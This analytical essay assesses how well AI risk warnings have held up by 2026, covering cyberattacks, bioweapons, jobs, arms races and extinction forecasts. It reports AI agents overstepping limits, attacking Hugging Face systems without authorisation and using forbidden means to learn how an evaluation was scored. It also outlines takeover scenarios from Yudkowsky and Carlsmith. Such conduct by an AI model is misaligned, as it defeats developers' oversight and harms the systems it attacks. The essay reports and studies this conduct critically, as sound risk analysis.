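The warning about cyberattacks has largely proved correct. AI systems have found serious flaws in important software and carried out a real attack without a person directing each step. But the worst versions, in which an AI disables a country's defences or takes over the internet, have not happened.

The evidence on weapons is mixed. AI is not publicly known to have given decisive help in any mass-casualty attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Companies have also added safeguards, so the lack of attacks could mean either that the danger was small or that the precautions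 worked.

Mass unemployment has not occurred. HRD America reported that the American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, Fortune reported, a small number in a workforce of about 170 million. But some of the best-known forecasts extend years into the future. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

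The warning about a race has come partly true. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for cancelling the May signing, and the order he later signed cut the requested testing period by about two-thirds, a mild case of competition weakening a precaution. No government has attacked another to stop it building AGI. In the IST survey, 54 per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, but that is a prediction and doesn't show that it is happening.

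Warnings about loss of control came true in a limited sense in July, when AI agents acted against real systems in ways their developers had not authorised. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is evidence that test environments can fail and that agents will sometimes use forbidden means to reach a goal. It is much weaker evidence that AI would try to escape human control permanently, or could succeed.

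Nobody can yet judge the forecasts of extinction, and some will remain hard to judge after their dates have passed. If people are still alive in 2036, that will be consistent both with Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10 per cent and with an estimate of one in a million.

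## Whether AGI warnings fit the pattern

In the second half of *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy examined seven living people who might be Cassandras. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. Nine years later, we can compare some of what he told them with what has happened.

### Yudkowsky in 2017

Yudkowsky feared *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. In a 2017 article, Clarke and Eddy described his view that such a system could rewrite its own software, copy itself onto servers around the world and take over whatever was connected to the internet. He told them superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late. He wanted researchers to build human ethics into AI from the start, but he expected to fail. Clarke told Big Think that he also wanted an international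 treaty to limit AI development, with monitoring.

In the article, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra and left the question open. Clarke said only that people like Yudkowsky deserve a hearing and that someone should examine their theories and data.

Clarke at first opposed including AI because he assumed anyone could unplug a computer that misbehaved. Eddy changed Clarke's mind by naming people who were worried, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Clarke himself says they were not experts in AI. His scheme puts expertise and data first, but he took this warning seriously because famous people did.

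The book also overstated expert agreement, claiming that nearly all experts expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within 70 years. Bayesian Investor replies that fewer than half did, and that Clarke and Eddy may have confused the explosion with AI reaching human level. Experts were openly divided at the time. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) answered the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had argued that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. They wrote that a machine more intelligent than the people who specified its goals could be dangerous without being malevolent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this problem in 1960.

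Software that writes software, one of Clarke's worries in 2017, is now routine. Lindsay (2025) mentions in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that developers at Anthropic use its model Claude to help write new versions of Claude. AI has improved over several years rather than overnight, through a series of weaker systems, some of which have misbehaved in public, so governments have had more notice than Yudkowsky expected. He could still be right that the last step will be sudden.

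His pessimism has hardly changed. Lawfare quotes a 2022 post in which he called survival "unattainable", and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* complains that neither man updates his views. It is hard to learn much from a forecaster whose confidence barely moves while the technology changes so much, even if he turns out to be right.

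### The four headings in 2026

Yudkowsky is no longer typical of people who warn about AGI. Company insiders such as Amodei and Hubinger see test results before outsiders do, so they meet Clarke's demand for data much better than Yudkowsky did in 2017, when his case was almost entirely theoretical. Their closest match in *Warnings* is Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the gene-editing method CRISPR and worried about how people would use it. Clarke's rule against anyone who has predicted a disaster before is hard to apply to Yudkowsky, who has predicted the same one for about twenty years without giving a date.

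AGI warnings fit the heading on decision-makers well, at least in Washington. No published federal rule makes anyone responsible for judging a sign that humans have lost control of an AI system. The Trump administration has its own plans for AI and dislikes regulation. The voluntary accord of September 2026 looks like satisficing, a term Clarke and Eddy applied in 2017 to a "wait and see" approach to AI. Britain also acknowledged the danger in 2023 but did not adopt binding rules.

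American intelligence agencies also acknowledge the danger briefly. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, counts three passages about it in their annual threat assessment. In one, the agencies call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". None mentions extinction, and Klippenstein concludes that AI mainly magnifies familiar threats. Such brief coverage is weak evidence of whether the agencies underestimate the danger. Analysts gave bin Laden three sentences in 1997, but most subjects covered that briefly probably deserve no more.

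Among the factors that concern the issue itself, first occurrence syndrome applies fully to loss of control and much less to cyberattacks. Clarke thinks the danger is harder to take seriously because people have already seen it in science fiction films, though that would be equally true if the danger were imaginary.

Clarke's last heading covers critics, and some of them do dispute the evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also question forecasts of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Most tests of this use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI has advanced rapidly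 on those. When Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

This criticism is useful because the critics name a measurement that could prove them wrong and plan to repeat it as models improve. It counts more against early dates than against the danger itself. Slow adoption also offers little protection from agents that break into systems, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without the company adopting them.

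Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because by AGI Lindsay means a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Lindsay's main argument, borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers "don't give a damn" and so cannot supply the judgment that war and politics require. Perhaps they can't, but an AI system can do a lot of damage without caring about anything. A year after Lindsay wrote, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

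### Warners who sell the product

Most ignored warners in the earlier cases were insiders, so Amodei's and Altman's access to presidents does not by itself make them different. The larger difference is that they are building the technology they warn about. Born did not control the derivatives market and Tenet did not control al-Qaeda, but Amodei could slow down Anthropic. He may sincerely believe that if Anthropic paused alone, it would only help less careful rivals. But a company that wanted publicity and favourable rules might also warn about AGI while building it, so this behaviour is poor evidence for either explanation.

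Critics have long distrusted the companies' motives. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. The same week Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that large companies were manufacturing fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Lindsay adds that defence contractors and the offices that buy from them also benefit from talk of a Chinese victory.

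David Sacks's suggestion of a "psyop" and Jensen Huang's complaint about too much alarm are part of the same line of argument. But the critics have interests too. Huang's company sells chips that a slowdown would make less valuable. Klippenstein thinks LeCun and Ng may be right about the companies, but notes that both promote models anyone can download, and that strict licensing would hurt the businesses behind those models.

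The companies may have amplified the warning, but it is also older than they are. Wiener wrote about the danger in 1960. Yudkowsky founded an institute to build superintelligence in 2000 and soon turned against the idea, more than ten years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Because many people on both sides have a stake in the question, tests that outsiders can repeat deserve more weight than anyone's statements.

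### Earlier alarms about AI

Some warnings about AI have overstated the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI overestimated the risk from GPT-2, but it correctly identified the kinds of harm, since people have used later models for all three. The nine-month delay also had little downside, although sceptics still cite it as a false alarm.

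Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected AI-generated video and audio to deceive voters on a large scale. That forecast was a false alarm, at least for that year. There were real cases, such as robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in the primary. But Meta reported that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

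The trial in which AI did not significantly help laboratory novices is harder to classify, because a trial with 153 people can miss a moderate effect. Anthropic and OpenAI presented their tighter biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution against a danger they could not rule out, which is a weaker claim than saying the danger was real.

All three alarms were about people misusing AI. They are a good reason to discount forecasts of imminent misuse, but a weaker reason to discount warnings about loss of control. A fair count would also include alarms that proved justified, such as the one about AI finding software flaws.

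### The comparison with 11 September

The 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks prompted several officials to compare AI with al-Qaeda. IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026) quotes Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, warning that the next strategic attack "may not involve hijacked airplanes". The committee's review quotes Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor, as saying that AI presents a challenge similar to the "failure of imagination" before 2001. Philip Bobbitt, a former Clinton official, wrote in the New York Times that AI-designed cyberattacks and germs were now as predictable as the 2001 attacks, which he claimed to have predicted in a 1999 memo.

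In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) draws the opposite lesson. Lawson, who wrote a book on exaggerated cybersecurity warnings, argues that officials before 2001 had too much imagination and worried about so many exotic technologies, especially cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, that they did not know where to concentrate. The record partly supports this, because the CIA worked out the signs of a chemical, biological or nuclear attack by al-Qaeda but not of one using airliners. However, worry about germ weapons does not explain why the FAA failed to strengthen cockpit doors. Lawson's history is a reason not to focus on one frightening scenario alone, but it does not show whether AI agents could do what Amodei describes.

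Buchanan's more useful point was that private companies hold the most important information about AI. In 2001 the clues were scattered among agencies that a president could order to cooperate. An AI company that finds something alarming can often decide for itself how much to tell the government.

Lawson (2026) makes a better argument about evidence in *The Day After 2*. AI companies expect a major AI catastrophe, probably a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months. They have been rehearsing for the aftermath and briefing members of Congress. Lawson objects that journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. Curveball's reports had the same weakness. An executive's essay, a company's rehearsal and a newspaper column about both may amount to little more than one warning. Congress has been listening, and the House Homeland Security Committee is due to hold a hearing on AI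 and encryption, *Not If, But When*, on 10 December 2026.

### "They laughed at the others too"

People who warn about AI often cite earlier disasters. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples, and Clarke and Eddy's 2017 article mentions the engineers who warned of the fault that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Such cases prove that people in authority can dismiss a true warning, but a warning is not likely to be true just because it was dismissed.

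Dismissal is evidence that a warning is true only if officials dismiss a larger share of true warnings than of false ones, and nobody has the figures to show that they do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 warnings are true, and that officials dismiss 80 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. They will dismiss 80 true warnings and 810 false ones, so a dismissed warning has about a 9 per cent chance of being true, slightly less than the 10 per cent chance for all warnings.

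Government inaction is very weak evidence against AGI warnings, because in this example officials fail to act almost as often when the danger is real as when it isn't. This undermines the argument that governments would be doing more if the danger were real. Sceptics who cite old panics about technology make a similar mistake, unless they can show that the new warning resembles the old ones in a way that matters.

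### What probability would justify each precaution

As with Iraq's weapons, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability that a warning is true exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. The figures below are illustrative guesses. The first two rows assume an attack that does $300 billion of damage, in line with Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions. The last row values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, far below the figure American regulators use.

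| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if the warning is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and drills for an attack by AI agents | $100 million | $30 billion (a tenth of the damage) | 0.3% |
| Three months of testing before major releases | $20 billion | $60 billion (a fifth of the damage) | 33% |
| An international halt lasting several years | $10 trillion | $800 trillion (a one-in-ten chance of preventing extinction) | 1.25% |

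Even a fairly firm sceptic should accept the plans and drills. Three months of testing is less clearly worthwhile on these figures, though the case for it would be stronger if the tests also reduced other dangers or took only one month.

Even a surprisingly low probability of danger seems enough to justify a halt. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, reports Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, which is far above that threshold, while most respondents in the IST survey were below it. But people also disagree about whether a halt would work. If some developers carried on in secret, a halt might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction. Even if the danger were certain, the halt would then cost more ($10 trillion) than the expected loss it prevented ($8 trillion). A halt that left the least careful developers in the lead could make things worse.

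Stakes this large also make the rule easy to abuse. At the same value per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify spending up to $8 billion to eliminate it, and anyone can invent a danger and assign it those odds. Using the rule therefore requires an independent reason to believe the probability.

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences and think resilience is the most neglected. Backup systems for banks and hospitals, for example, would also help after an attack by human hackers or an ordinary breakdown, so they may be worth buying even if an AI attack is unlikely, though these systems would do little against a permanent loss of control over AI.

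### Is there an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls calculation?

Frisch and Peierls turned a vague fear into a few pages that a sceptical physicist could check. The warning about AI cyberattacks can now be checked in a comparable way, because testers can give a model a copy of a real network and see whether it breaks in.

Warnings about losing control of AI do not fit the pattern. Forecasters extrapolate trends in what AI can do, and Lindsay objects that reports such as "AI 2027", a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, look precise but depend on dubious assumptions. Even a perfect extrapolation would show only when AI would reach a certain level of skill, not whether people could still control it.

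The closest attempt is probably a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it. The steps are that by 2070 it will be possible to build AI that plans and acts at a high level (65 per cent); people will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent); making such systems safe will be much harder than making ones that merely look useful (40 per cent); some will seek power in harmful ways (65 per cent); this will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent); and that loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 per cent.

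Critics can say which step they reject, an advantage over a single number like Hubinger's. But the inputs are judgments, and no laboratory can measure them as British physicists measured the cross-section of uranium-235. Small errors in the six estimates also multiply. If each were a third lower, the total would fall from about 5 per cent to less than half of 1 per cent. That would reverse the table's conclusion about a halt, whereas Frisch and Peierls's conclusion held despite a much larger error.

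Some inputs may become measurable. Kapoor and colleagues' tests of open-ended research bear on one of the most important, whether AI can improve itself without people. If agents began to pass those tests, forecasters who otherwise disagree would have a result they could all check.

The response to AGI also resembles the response to the bomb warning, which was to build the bomb first. Lindsay quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI will provide a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage", and the fear that China might develop it first seems to have influenced the Trump administration more than any warning about control. In 1941 building the bomb at least addressed the danger Frisch and Peierls had described of Germany alone having it, but a lead over China would not protect Americans from an AI system that nobody could control.
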